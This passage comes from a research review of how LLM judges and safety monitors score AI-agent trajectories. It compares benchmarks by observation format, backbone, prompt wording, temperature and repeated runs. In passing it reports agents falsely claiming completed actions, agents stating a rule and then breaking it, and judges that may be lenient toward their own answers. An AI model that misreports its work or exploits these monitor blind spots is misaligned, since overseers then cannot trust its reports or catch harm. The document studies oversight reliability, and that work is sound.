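The way a judge receives the steps also affects its score. Switching from consecutive windows to sampled steps cut GPT-4o's F1 by 15.5 points and raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 2.6. Sampling can skip the harmful step, but consecutive windows give a judge more chances for a false alarm. A typical trajectory has seven steps and makes two windows, while the longest has 46 steps and makes ten. If a judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each safe window, it would flag 19% of safe trajectories with two windows and 65% of those with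 ten.

### What the MobileRisk table can support

With 204 trajectories, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. On consecutive windows, the best and worst backbones are 4.4 points apart, or nine trajectories, and the worst isn't clearly better than a coin toss.

Since all the judges scored the same trajectories, a paired comparison could be more precise. Whether a lead is statistically clear depends on how many trajectories only one of the two judges got right. A nine-trajectory lead would be clear if there were fewer than about 20 such trajectories, but two judges with unrelated errors at these accuracies would produce about 99. The published table doesn't include these paired outcomes, so it can't establish that any of the six judges is better than those ranked next to it.

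The step scores may not follow their published formula, which gives a safe trajectory full marks when the judge flags none of its steps. Under that formula, a judge that never flagged anything would score 50, well above every backbone in the table. GPT-4o mini's score of 12.5 would mean that it wrongly flagged at least three-quarters of the safe trajectories, though it flagged only 9% of them in consecutive windows. That is possible, since a judge that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, but the published scores may instead average over the unsafe trajectories alone.

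The effects of format and backbone also can't be separated in the table. Sun and colleagues gave the vision models screenshots and gave the only text-only model, gpt-oss-120B, accessibility trees. gpt-oss-120B had the best step score and the worst accuracy on sampled steps. Either result could come from the accessibility tree, the model or the combination. Finding out would require giving the vision models accessibility trees too, which they can read as text.

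It is unclear whether the judges were given the user's instruction. According to the evaluation protocol they were, but according to an appendix, instructions are never shown to detectors, and the printed prompts list only screens and actions as input. This could matter a lot for over-automation, the largest category of unsafe behavior in MobileRisk at 18.6%, because an action such as deleting forty notifications is fine if the user asked for it.

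### Adding fixed rules to the judge

Sun and colleagues designed MobileRisk partly to test a hybrid detector, which combines a judge with a rule-based verifier. At each step, the verifier compares a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the phone's file records with the previous step's hash to catch changes that never appear on screen. It also searches the screen's text for sensitive words and for patterns such as credit card numbers. In the standard mode, the hybrid labels a trajectory unsafe if either the judge or the verifier flags it. Because the verifier can only add flags, it cannot lower recall or raise specificity compared with the judge alone.

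| Backbone | Judge alone: caught / false alarms | Hybrid: caught / false alarms | Hybrid accuracy | Hybrid F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | about 54 / 33 | about 78 / 34 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 / 39 | 80 / 57 | 61.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51 / 29 | 78 / 56 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 / 41 | 83 / 68 | 57.4 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 56 / 41 | 80 / 63 | 58.3 | 65.3 |
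| GPT-4o mini | 25 / 9 | 69 / 45 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Flag everything | 102 / 102 | | 50.0 | 66.7 |

With consecutive windows, the hybrid's F1 is between 9 and 27 points higher than the judge's alone. For GPT-4o, the verifier added 27 correct detections but also 27 false alarms, so F1 rose by 10 points while accuracy didn't change. A judge that flagged all 204 trajectories as unsafe would have an F1 of 66.7. Only two of the six hybrids exceed that, and none of the judges do on their own.

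The hybrid with Claude 4.5 Sonnet looks much better than the rest, but its numbers are hard to reconcile with theirs. The verifier doesn't depend on the backbone. It added 36 false alarms to those of GPT-4o mini, so it must flag at least 36 safe trajectories by itself, yet the hybrid with Claude 4.5 Sonnet appears to have only about 34 false alarms in total. Three of the four accuracies published for this backbone also don't correspond to a whole number of trajectories out of 204. It may have been tested on a slightly different set of cases, which would make its results not quite comparable with those of the other backbones.

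Sun and colleagues defend the high false alarm rate by arguing that a false alarm only pauses the agent, while a missed violation can destroy data. This is reasonable for a bank transfer. But the GPT-4o hybrid flagged 56 of 102 safe trajectories, and people probably wouldn't keep using a phone assistant that stopped for approval in more than half of its harmless tasks. One typical false alarm came from a request to clear an app's cache, which changes the file records as the user wanted.

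With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, requiring both the judge and the verifier to flag a trajectory, instead of either one, cut F1 from 70.2 to 52.8 and accuracy from 73.2 to 66.5. Sun and colleagues note that the stricter rule gives fewer false alarms, so a developer might prefer it where interruptions are a serious problem.

### Changing the format with the backbone fixed

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges and varied the observation format and the judge's model separately. The study collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents running on four models, with tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and filling in business software. Six experts labeled whether each agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Where two people labeled the same trajectories, they agreed on 89.3% of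 the success labels.

The judges that Lù and colleagues designed all receive the goal, the list of actions and the agent's stated reasoning. Some also receive the final state of the browser, as an accessibility tree, a screenshot or both. The next table shows how well the judges detected side effects. The last column is an estimate from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test trajectories having side effects.

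| Backbone | Final state shown | Precision | Recall | Harmless trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Accessibility tree | 7.2% | 70.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | Both | 6.5% | 31.9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | Neither | 7.2% | 76.4% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 7.7% | 91.7% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 7.5% | 90.3% | 78% |
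| Qwen2.5-VL | Accessibility tree | 9.0% | 55.6% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Screenshot | 8.8% | 58.3% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accessibility tree | 14.0% | 34.7% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% | 19% |

The observation format changed how often GPT-4o mini flagged a trajectory but had little effect on how well it distinguished trajectories with side effects from those without. Replacing the accessibility tree with a screenshot cut recall from 70.8% to 31.9%, but false alarms rose and fell with recall. Precision never got much above the base rate of about 6.5%, which is what flagging at random would give. Recall was highest when the judge saw no final state at all, so the higher recall with accessibility trees is not good evidence that they reveal side effects that screenshots hide.

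Changing the observation format changes the ranking of backbones by recall, but not by precision or F1. By recall, the order with accessibility trees is GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-VL, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With screenshots, GPT-4o mini drops from second to last, and tau between the two orders is 0.33. By precision or F1, all four backbones keep the same order under both formats, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and GPT-4o mini last. The recall ranking mostly reflects how readily each model flags things, and with accessibility trees it puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most precise judge, last.

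The format mattered less for judging task success. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree, 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither. Lù and colleagues suggest that extra information distracted the judge, since adding the tree to the screenshot lowered its precision. The drop is small and may not occur with other models. The ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by precision depended on the format. GPT-4o was one point ahead with accessibility trees, and Claude was 1.3 points ahead with screenshots.

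Some errors came from missing evidence. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without a screenshot accepted this. Other judges accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the agents. Experts judged that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 33.0% of tasks, GPT-4o in 31.3%, Qwen2.5-VL in 22.3% and Llama 3.3 in 17.0%. A GPT-4o judge given accessibility trees ranked them in the same order, though it overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 9.4 points and Llama 3.3 by only 0.5. The benchmarks' own fixed rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (19.5% against 16.3%), partly because they counted correct answers with unexpected wording as failures.

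Success and side effects are both different from safety. An agent can fully complete a harmful request, and a side effect such as buying an extra box of cereal can be harmless. The experiment still shows that changing the format can more than double a judge's recall without making it much better at distinguishing positive cases from negative ones. In a safety benchmark that reports only recall, such a change could look like better judgment.

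### When the fault leaves no trace in the evidence

Whatever its backbone, a judge can't detect a fault that its input doesn't reveal, but it can appear to. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each refund request correctly, then a program inserts one fault and replays the run, so the labels are exact without annotators. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply is word for word the same as in the clean version. For example, the agent may issue a refund without checking that the customer is eligible.

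A judge running on Qwen2.5 14B was given only the customer's request and the final reply, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected them, because its input was the same as in the clean runs. It also flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. In all 33, the customer had a claim to a refund or had already received one, and the judge's recall was high for faults that occur in such cases.

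Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean counterparts that it flags. On these 200 faults it is zero for the judge that saw only the reply. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the clean runs. A follow-up kept that instruction fixed and varied only the evidence, and paired discrimination again rose from about zero to 1.00. (Changing the instruction had a smaller effect.)

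More evidence didn't help the judge catch faults in the reply itself. In 50 runs the agent ended with one of four invented promises or claims, such as having canceled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge with the full record caught one of the four in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It usually discussed the reply, and sometimes quoted the false sentence, but accepted it.

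The judge's underlying model mattered just as much. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs when given the full record and the same instructions. The next table shows how changing the model affects a judge ranking.

| Judge | Recall | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 0.99 | 100% | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, every step | 0.86 | 0% | +0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reply only | 0.61 | 33% | +0.16 |

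The judge with the highest recall is the only one of the three that cannot tell faulty runs from clean ones. A different prompt might have fixed this, but Mohammadi tried only one with this model.

All these results depend on which faults the program inserted. In a further test, Qwen2.5 14B acted as the support agent for 60 runs, and a rule-based checker marked 13 of them as faulty. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47. The judge that saw every step flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In all 13 faulty runs the agent stopped too early, which usually shows in the reply. So the better format depends on where an agent's typical faults show up, and a benchmark of inserted faults can't show where that is. The faults here are also breaches of procedure in a single simulated business, and many are harmless to the customer.

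### Transcripts and the state of the system

Even a complete transcript can omit harm, because a tool may change something without reporting it. Chen and colleagues' *REDAgentBench* (2026) compares what a transcript suggests with what happened to the system. It consists of 1,661 attack cases in simulated workspaces, email accounts, browsers, banks and file stores. According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of the study, judging from the transcript gave harm rates 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than checking the state of the environment.

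The average attack success rate was 65.7%. If the gap applies around that level, a judge that reads transcripts misses a net total of roughly 12% to 18% of the harm. The number of missed cases could be higher, because the judge may also count some failed attempts as successes, which would partly offset the misses.

An agent's stated reasoning can mislead a judge too. In 17.9% of the confirmed harmful actions in *REDAgentBench*, the agent stated the relevant rule and then broke it. A judge that treats such a statement as a sign of compliance would mark some of these actions as safe.

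The study also varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents using the same Qwen-plus model carried out harmful actions in 69.9% of cases in the Hermes harness and 61.1% in OpenAI's Codex. This 8.8-point difference is as large as many differences between models, but a leaderboard that lists only the model's name would not show it.

A grader can also make the opposite error and count an action that never happened. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked whether the tools in agent benchmarks do what they report. In one benchmark, a tool returns a message saying that it has saved a change when it has saved nothing, and the benchmark's grader accepts that message as evidence of the change. A safety judge would make the equivalent error if it counted a harmful deletion that never took place.

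Some newer benchmarks give the judge several kinds of evidence and tell it which kinds are more reliable. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge receives the conversation, tool events, file changes, network activity and the state of simulated services. Its instructions give tool events and observed changes more weight than unsupported claims in the agent's final answer. *HarnessRisk* compared the judge's verdicts on attack success with fixed checks in 360 trajectories, and its verdicts on other questions, such as whether an attack left lasting changes, with human labels in a separate set of 300. This division is sensible because a program can check whether a file changed, but deciding whether an agent noticed an attack requires interpretation.

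*AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer-use tasks, giving them screenshots and action logs but not the full state of each application. Tools for working through this evidence improved judges built on some backbone models and had no effect on others. The study does not establish why, and suggests comparing different ways of selecting screenshots and handling long records within one common harness. Judge rankings were similar across three subsets of cases, each selected by difficulty using a different model (Spearman's rho between 0.963 and 0.975).

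*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) describes a design that could separate a judge's use of evidence from its other tendencies. A planning program completes a task in a simulated world, and the researchers make two variants of the record. One removes some early evidence but keeps the successful outcome. The other replays the same actions in an altered world, so the task fails. A judge that relies on the evidence should become less confident about the first variant and change its verdict on the second. The judge assesses task success rather than safety, but the same method would work with an instruction planted in only one version of a trajectory.

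### Changing the backbone with the record fixed

Differences between backbone models are easier to interpret when every judge reads the same text. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four small backbones on ASSEBench, a set of agent records with safety labels. They tested each model without further training, after fine-tuning on safety data, and as part of AgentAuditor, which looks up external safety guidelines before each judgment.

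| Backbone | Recall, untrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 41.1% | 84.2% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 23.7% | 81.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 76.6% | 78.0% |

Untrained recall ranges from 16% to 50% across the four models. Qwen3Guard, the only trained safety classifier among them, caught fewer unsafe records than a general model of the same size. Its developers trained it mainly for conversations, so its lower recall may reflect a mismatch with agent records more than the quality of the classifier.

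The ranking of the backbones also depends on the system they are used in. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is the best of the four after fine-tuning and the worst with AgentAuditor, and tau between the two sets of accuracy scores is −0.67. Results varied by 2 to 7 points between training runs, so some of these reversals could be chance, but the 13-point drop for Qwen3-4B-Instruct probably isn't. Hong and colleagues' method, which gives the model a compressed representation of the whole trajectory alongside the full record, had recall between 85% and 89% on all four backbones. Good training can apparently remove most of the difference between them, at least on cases similar to the training data.

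Every judge in the tables so far runs on a model from 2025 or earlier. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models, including several from 2026, on 2,904 coding-agent trajectories. The trajectories came from real coding sessions into which an LLM inserted failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorized deletions and ignored instructions. Every judge received the same instructions and the full trajectory, and scored it on a written scale for the relevant type of failure, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). The design therefore does isolate the effect of the judge's underlying model.

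The models differed systematically in how severely they judged violations. Claude models often identified a violation correctly but discounted it, especially if the session looked like local development work. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations the least. Apollo Research gives scores for two example trajectories. In Example 1, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production process, which changed live data. In Example 2, an agent saved a website token to a file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

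| Judge | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

If a company sent everything scoring 7 or more to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see both cases with GPT-5.5 as the judge and neither with any of the three Claude models. A lower threshold for the Claude models would help, but a threshold of 5 for Opus 4.8 may not be equivalent to 7 for GPT-5.5, because a model can overrate minor failures and underrate serious ones.

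The judges agreed much more on the order of trajectories than on their scores. Spearman's rho between Opus 4.8 and the reference scores was 0.90, the highest of any single model. Several judges could therefore produce similar lists of the fifty worst trajectories but very different counts of trajectories that exceed a limit. Opus 4.8 was the best judge for ranking trajectories, but selecting by average distance from the reference score favored GPT-5.5.

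Letting models reason before they answered raised rho by 0.06 to 0.09 for small models and hardly changed it for the strongest ones. Apollo Research suggests that strong models already got most of the benefit from the written justification they were required to give. Within a single judge, rho also differed by up to about 0.15 between types of failure, and deletions were generally easier to score and ignored instructions harder.

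The reference scores are the study's main weakness. They come from a series of LLMs that knew which failure had been inserted, so a judge does well by agreeing with other LLMs. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their opinion in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. That is good evidence against large errors, but weaker evidence against a subtle preference for one model family's way of scoring.

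Two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, agreed with each other (rho of 0.93) more closely than any model agreed with the reference. Models from the same family also made similar errors. The correlation between two models' deviations from the reference reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Agreement between two judges from one family is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between judges from different families. Averaging Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 raised rho from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo Research chose these combinations on the same data it used to score them, so the gains on new cases may be smaller.

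## Experiments that change the instructions or repeat the run

Apollo Research could compare 16 backbones because it gave every judge the same instructions. Other experiments keep the backbone fixed and either rewrite the instructions or run the judge again with nothing changed. If verdicts change in either case, part of a leaderboard's order comes from the choice of instructions or from chance, factors that readers are rarely told about.

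### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six target models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and the judge assessed every answer with all 12 prompts. The prompts differ in three ways:

- Half ask the judge to break an answer into claims and assess each one. The other half ask for a single overall verdict.
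- Half give the judge an expert persona, and half only describe the task.
- Each of the four resulting combinations comes in three wordings, v1 to v3, which Zhang treats as equivalent in meaning.

All 12 define an answer as harmful if it contains specific, actionable information that enables the behavior in the request. The table shows the percentage of answers flagged. The two columns of averages are calculated from Zhang's published rates.

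| Target model | Lowest of 12 prompts | Highest of 12 prompts | Average, claim by claim | Average, overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 29.8 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 14.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 11.2 | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The same judge, given the same DeepSeek V3 answers and the same definition of harm, flagged nearly three times as many under the strictest prompt as under the most lenient. Most of the difference comes from the prompt's wording. Switching from v2 to v3 wording, with the persona and claim-by-claim structure fixed, raised DeepSeek's rate by 20 percentage points. Averaged over all targets, the judge flagged 17.0% of answers with v3 prompts, 11.0% with v1 and 8.4% with v2. Changing the structure shifted the average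 by only about 3 points, and changing the framing shifted it by less than 2.

These results would be hard to predict by reading the prompts. One v2 system prompt reads "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation," and its v3 counterpart reads "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric." The judge flagged 20.3% of DeepSeek's answers with the v2 prompt and 37.5% with the v3 prompt.

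Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the prompts give different results but not which result is right. The true rate for DeepSeek could be near either end of the range, or outside it. Zhang concludes that safety benchmarks are under-specified, which is a weaker claim than saying they are inaccurate.

### Why the ranking mostly survived

The target rankings changed much less than the rates. Mean tau between the rankings from two prompts was 0.89, so on average two prompts put less than one of the 15 pairs of models in a different order. In the published rates, only two pairs changed places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped with Kimi K2.5 under one prompt and with GLM-5 under two, and it tied with GLM-5 under a third.

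A stricter prompt usually raises most models' rates together, which leaves their order alone. Two models swap only if the prompt affects one of them more than the other by at least the gap between them. DeepSeek was always at least 5 points above the next model, so it came last with all 12 prompts. GLM-5 and Claude were much closer. With claim-by-claim prompts GLM-5's rate was 3.8 points higher on average, and with overall verdicts the gap disappeared. So the structure of the prompt, which had little effect on the average rate, determined whether Claude looked safer than GLM-5 or about equally safe. (Claude was also the judge here, and Zhang didn't test whether it treats its own answers differently.)

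MiniMax M2 came first with every prompt except one, where it tied with GPT-4.1, but its lead is less secure than this suggests. Asking for an overall verdict raised the average rate of all the other models and lowered MiniMax's from 2.8% to 0.4%. Zhang describes MiniMax's position as stable, but when Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 differed between at least two of the 12 prompts in 51.5% of the resamples.

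These resampling figures are easy to misread because a resample counts if any two of the 12 prompts disagree about which model is ahead. A near-tie under one prompt can therefore be enough to make the figure high. The figure for GPT-4.1 and Kimi is 55.8%, though no prompt puts Kimi ahead in the original data.

Copyright requests account for most of the effect of prompt wording. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their flagged rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The average flagged rate for all requests differs by about 12 points between the most lenient prompt and the strictest, and copyright requests contribute roughly 10 of those points. This is approximate because the published category averages imply a lower overall rate than the main results do. Prompt wording might matter far less on a benchmark without copyright cases.

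Zhang suggests that copyright answers are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The shared definition of harm probably makes this worse. If a model recites song lyrics on request, the answer is itself the violation, but it's unclear whether lyrics count as "actionable information". The judge has to interpret the definition in such cases, and small differences in wording may change its decision. By contrast, the judge flagged no harassment answers with any prompt, so the wording made no difference there.

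### Three judges, each with different prompts

In a supplementary experiment, Zhang divided the same 12 prompts among three judges. Mean kappa between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.47, and mean tau fell from 0.89 to 0.74. A tau of 0.74 corresponds to about two reversed pairs out of 15.

GLM-5 had the highest average flagged rate of the three judges, at 14.2%, but it may not be the strictest, because Zhang gave it all the v3 prompts. When Claude was the only judge, it flagged more answers with v3 than with any other version. The next table compares each judge's average rate with Claude's average on the same prompts when Claude was the only judge.

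| Prompts | Judge in the supplement | Its flagged rate | Claude's rate on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2, claim by claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| v1 and v2, overall verdict | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| v3, both structures | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With matching prompts, GLM-5 and MiniMax were each about 3 points more lenient than Claude. GLM-5 had looked strict because its prompt had the strictest wording.

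The choice of judge seems to affect the ranking, since tau fell even though both experiments used the same 12 prompts. The size of the effect is unclear because each judge received only one group of prompts, and a different allocation could have produced a larger or smaller drop. To separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompts, every judge would have to use every prompt.

All three judges were also target models, so each assessed some of its own answers. In an appendix table that appears to come from this experiment, GLM-5's flagged rate has a range of 6.4 points, compared with 18.6 when Claude was the only judge. If the table does come from this experiment, GLM-5 flagged at most about 14% of its own answers with v3 prompts, whereas Claude had flagged 21% to 27%. GLM-5 may have been lenient toward its own answers, but Zhang did not test for this.

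### When the definition of safety changes

A judge should respond to new facts or a different rule but ignore a change of wording. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tests this with ten general models and three trained safety classifiers. In most of the experiments, the judges decide whether a user's request is safe.

Background facts helped when the judges didn't already know them. One test set has 194 English requests that depend on slang or events from after July 2024, around the end of the judges' training data. Short explanations of the unfamiliar terms raised F1 by 0.06 on average. OpenAI's gpt-oss gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On a second set, with 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges already knew most of them. Giving the judges explanations written for other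 requests did little harm on either set.

Changing the definition of safety worked much less well. The judges were about equally accurate with the standard definition and with no definition, which suggests they had learned something close to it in training. The researchers then wrote two variants. One counts any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counts even neutral information as unsafe if it touches on a listed category, so asking where to find help for self-harm would be a violation. On the multilingual set, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under these variants, but the judges changed only about 5%.

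The judges can follow a strange rule if it doesn't conflict with what they learned about safety. When the definition made ball sports the only unsafe topic, most judges sorted sports-related requests without error. Harmful requests unrelated to sports counted as "safe" under this rule, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still applied their usual standards and misclassified 15% to 45% of them.

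The researchers kept the modified definitions but removed every mention of safety, and asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2. With these instructions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have.

Trivial rewording strongly affected Zhang's judge, while a new rule barely affected these judges, perhaps because instructions have the most influence when neither verdict is clearly more likely. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that judges were more likely to change a verdict on requests with rare words, and verdicts on Zhang's copyright cases may be similarly uncertain. Neither study tested this explanation with both rewording and new rules.

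On a leaderboard, a judge that ignores the definition it is given is harder to detect than one that is sensitive to wording. A company that writes its own policy into the judge's prompt may get scores based on the judge developer's policy instead. Those scores would look stable because changing the written policy would hardly affect them. High agreement with human labels might not reveal the problem either, because a judge's accuracy did not predict how well it adapted to a new definition.

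### Layout changes and edited transcripts

The RAND Corporation has built a tool that tests judges by making small changes to the answers they assess. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four judges, using a set of essays and three safety benchmarks: HarmBench, FORTRESS (misuse that threatens national security or public safety) and AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents).

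One group of tests changes only an answer's layout, by altering blank lines, spaces between words or indentation. On HarmBench, the judges' verdicts matched the expected label 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the change, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On FORTRESS, they matched 73% to 83% of the time. Dev and colleagues describe the judges as robust on both benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the HarmBench results.

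The layout changes may not have caused all of these errors. The score compares each verdict with the expected label, so a verdict that was already wrong before the change counts the same as one that became wrong after it. A fairer baseline is the average score when judges assessed exact copies of the same answer, which was 68% on HarmBench and 83% on FORTRESS. Compared with that baseline, changing the layout lowered the score by 7 to 18 points on HarmBench and by 1 to 11 points on FORTRESS. These drops are very uncertain because the tests used only ten original cases from each benchmark.

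For AgentHarm, the tool edits an agent's transcript to make it either violate or satisfy the benchmark's criteria, and people correct any faulty edits. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judged 29 of 32 edited transcripts correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 correctly. Claude missed 5 of the 16 violations and Gemini missed 2, but Gemini flagged 4 of the 16 clean transcripts.

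### Identical requests, different verdicts

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. How often this happens depends largely on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely next words. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, so many developers assume that the same request will always produce the same verdict.

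In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested this assumption on a government tool. Japan's AI safety institute has offered the tool as free software since September 2025 and says it puts the institute's evaluation guidelines into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba found that the tool calls its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applies. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline cases passed about half the time.

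Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In 690 calls to models from two providers, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline cases still changed between runs, even when Tamba forced the model to consider only the most likely word. Users can no longer set a temperature on some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The remaining variation probably comes from the providers' servers. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. This can reverse the verdict if the judge assigns "safe" and "unsafe" almost equal probabilities.

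Tamba's seven cases were borderline, so they don't show how often verdicts flip on a whole benchmark. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 choose the safer answer in each of 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. When they reran the judges at temperature zero, each judge changed between 0% and 5.7% of its verdicts, with GPT-4 Turbo the least consistent. Most of the changes canceled out, and the win rates each judge gave the compared models moved by less than 1 point. But swapping the order of the two answers in the prompt moved win rates by up to 29 points.

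Flips on borderline cases matter most when a single verdict has consequences, for example when one failed test blocks a release. They have less effect on the overall flagged rate. If 20 cases out of 400 were decided by coin toss, the flagged rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Random flips on that scale can't explain the 20-point effect of wording in Zhang's experiment, but they could easily explain one of the swaps between Claude and GLM-5, whose rates with that prompt were 13.1% and 12.9%.

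Repeated runs can still reorder a list if its entries have similar scores. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded the same medical answers on two days at temperature zero. The two days' rankings of 13 types of inserted error had a tau of 0.81, or about 7 reversed pairs out of 78. That is lower than the 0.89 between Zhang's differently worded prompts, though the lists differ in length and subject. Zhang ran each prompt only once, so some of the disagreement between prompts could be ordinary variation between runs.

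Rankings are less likely to change between repeated runs when the entries' scores are far apart. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average standard deviation of repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01. Scores averaged over five runs still had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true levels, but the test used only three levels, set far apart.

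Rescoring the same answers also doesn't show how much the target models' answers vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Zhang collected only one answer per request, so a second set of answers might have changed the ranking too.

### An audit with pass marks set in advance

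The most thorough study of repeated requests is about arithmetic, not safety. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to test whether a judge model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. Before collecting data, they set minimum consistency levels for the judge. The judge fell below those levels twice, so they published an audit of it instead of testing their original question.

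In Zhu and Zhang's first design, the judge answered A or B, and the prompt specified which letter meant "correct". Swapping the letters changed the judge's probabilities by a median of about 2 percentage points, but it tended to reverse the ranking of the four solutions to a problem (median rho of −0.63). Zhu and Zhang then asked every question with both letter assignments and averaged the results. Repeated measurements differed by a median of 0.7 points, but the median rho between their rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90.

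The rankings were unstable because, for about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, and the judge gave them nearly identical probabilities. More sampling wouldn't have solved this. In a simulation with 748,000 calls, the judge didn't reach 0.90 in any of 500 attempts. Rerunning a safety leaderboard likewise won't establish an order among models that are almost equally safe.

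In the second design, the judge ranked ten solutions. A day later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of these requests unchanged, and 78 produced exactly the same ranking, short of the 99 they had required. The results look much better by other measures. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of pairs kept their order, for an average tau of about 0.97. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching to an easier measure after seeing the data. They recommend choosing a measure that matches the intended use, so someone who only needs the best candidate should test whether the top choice is stable.

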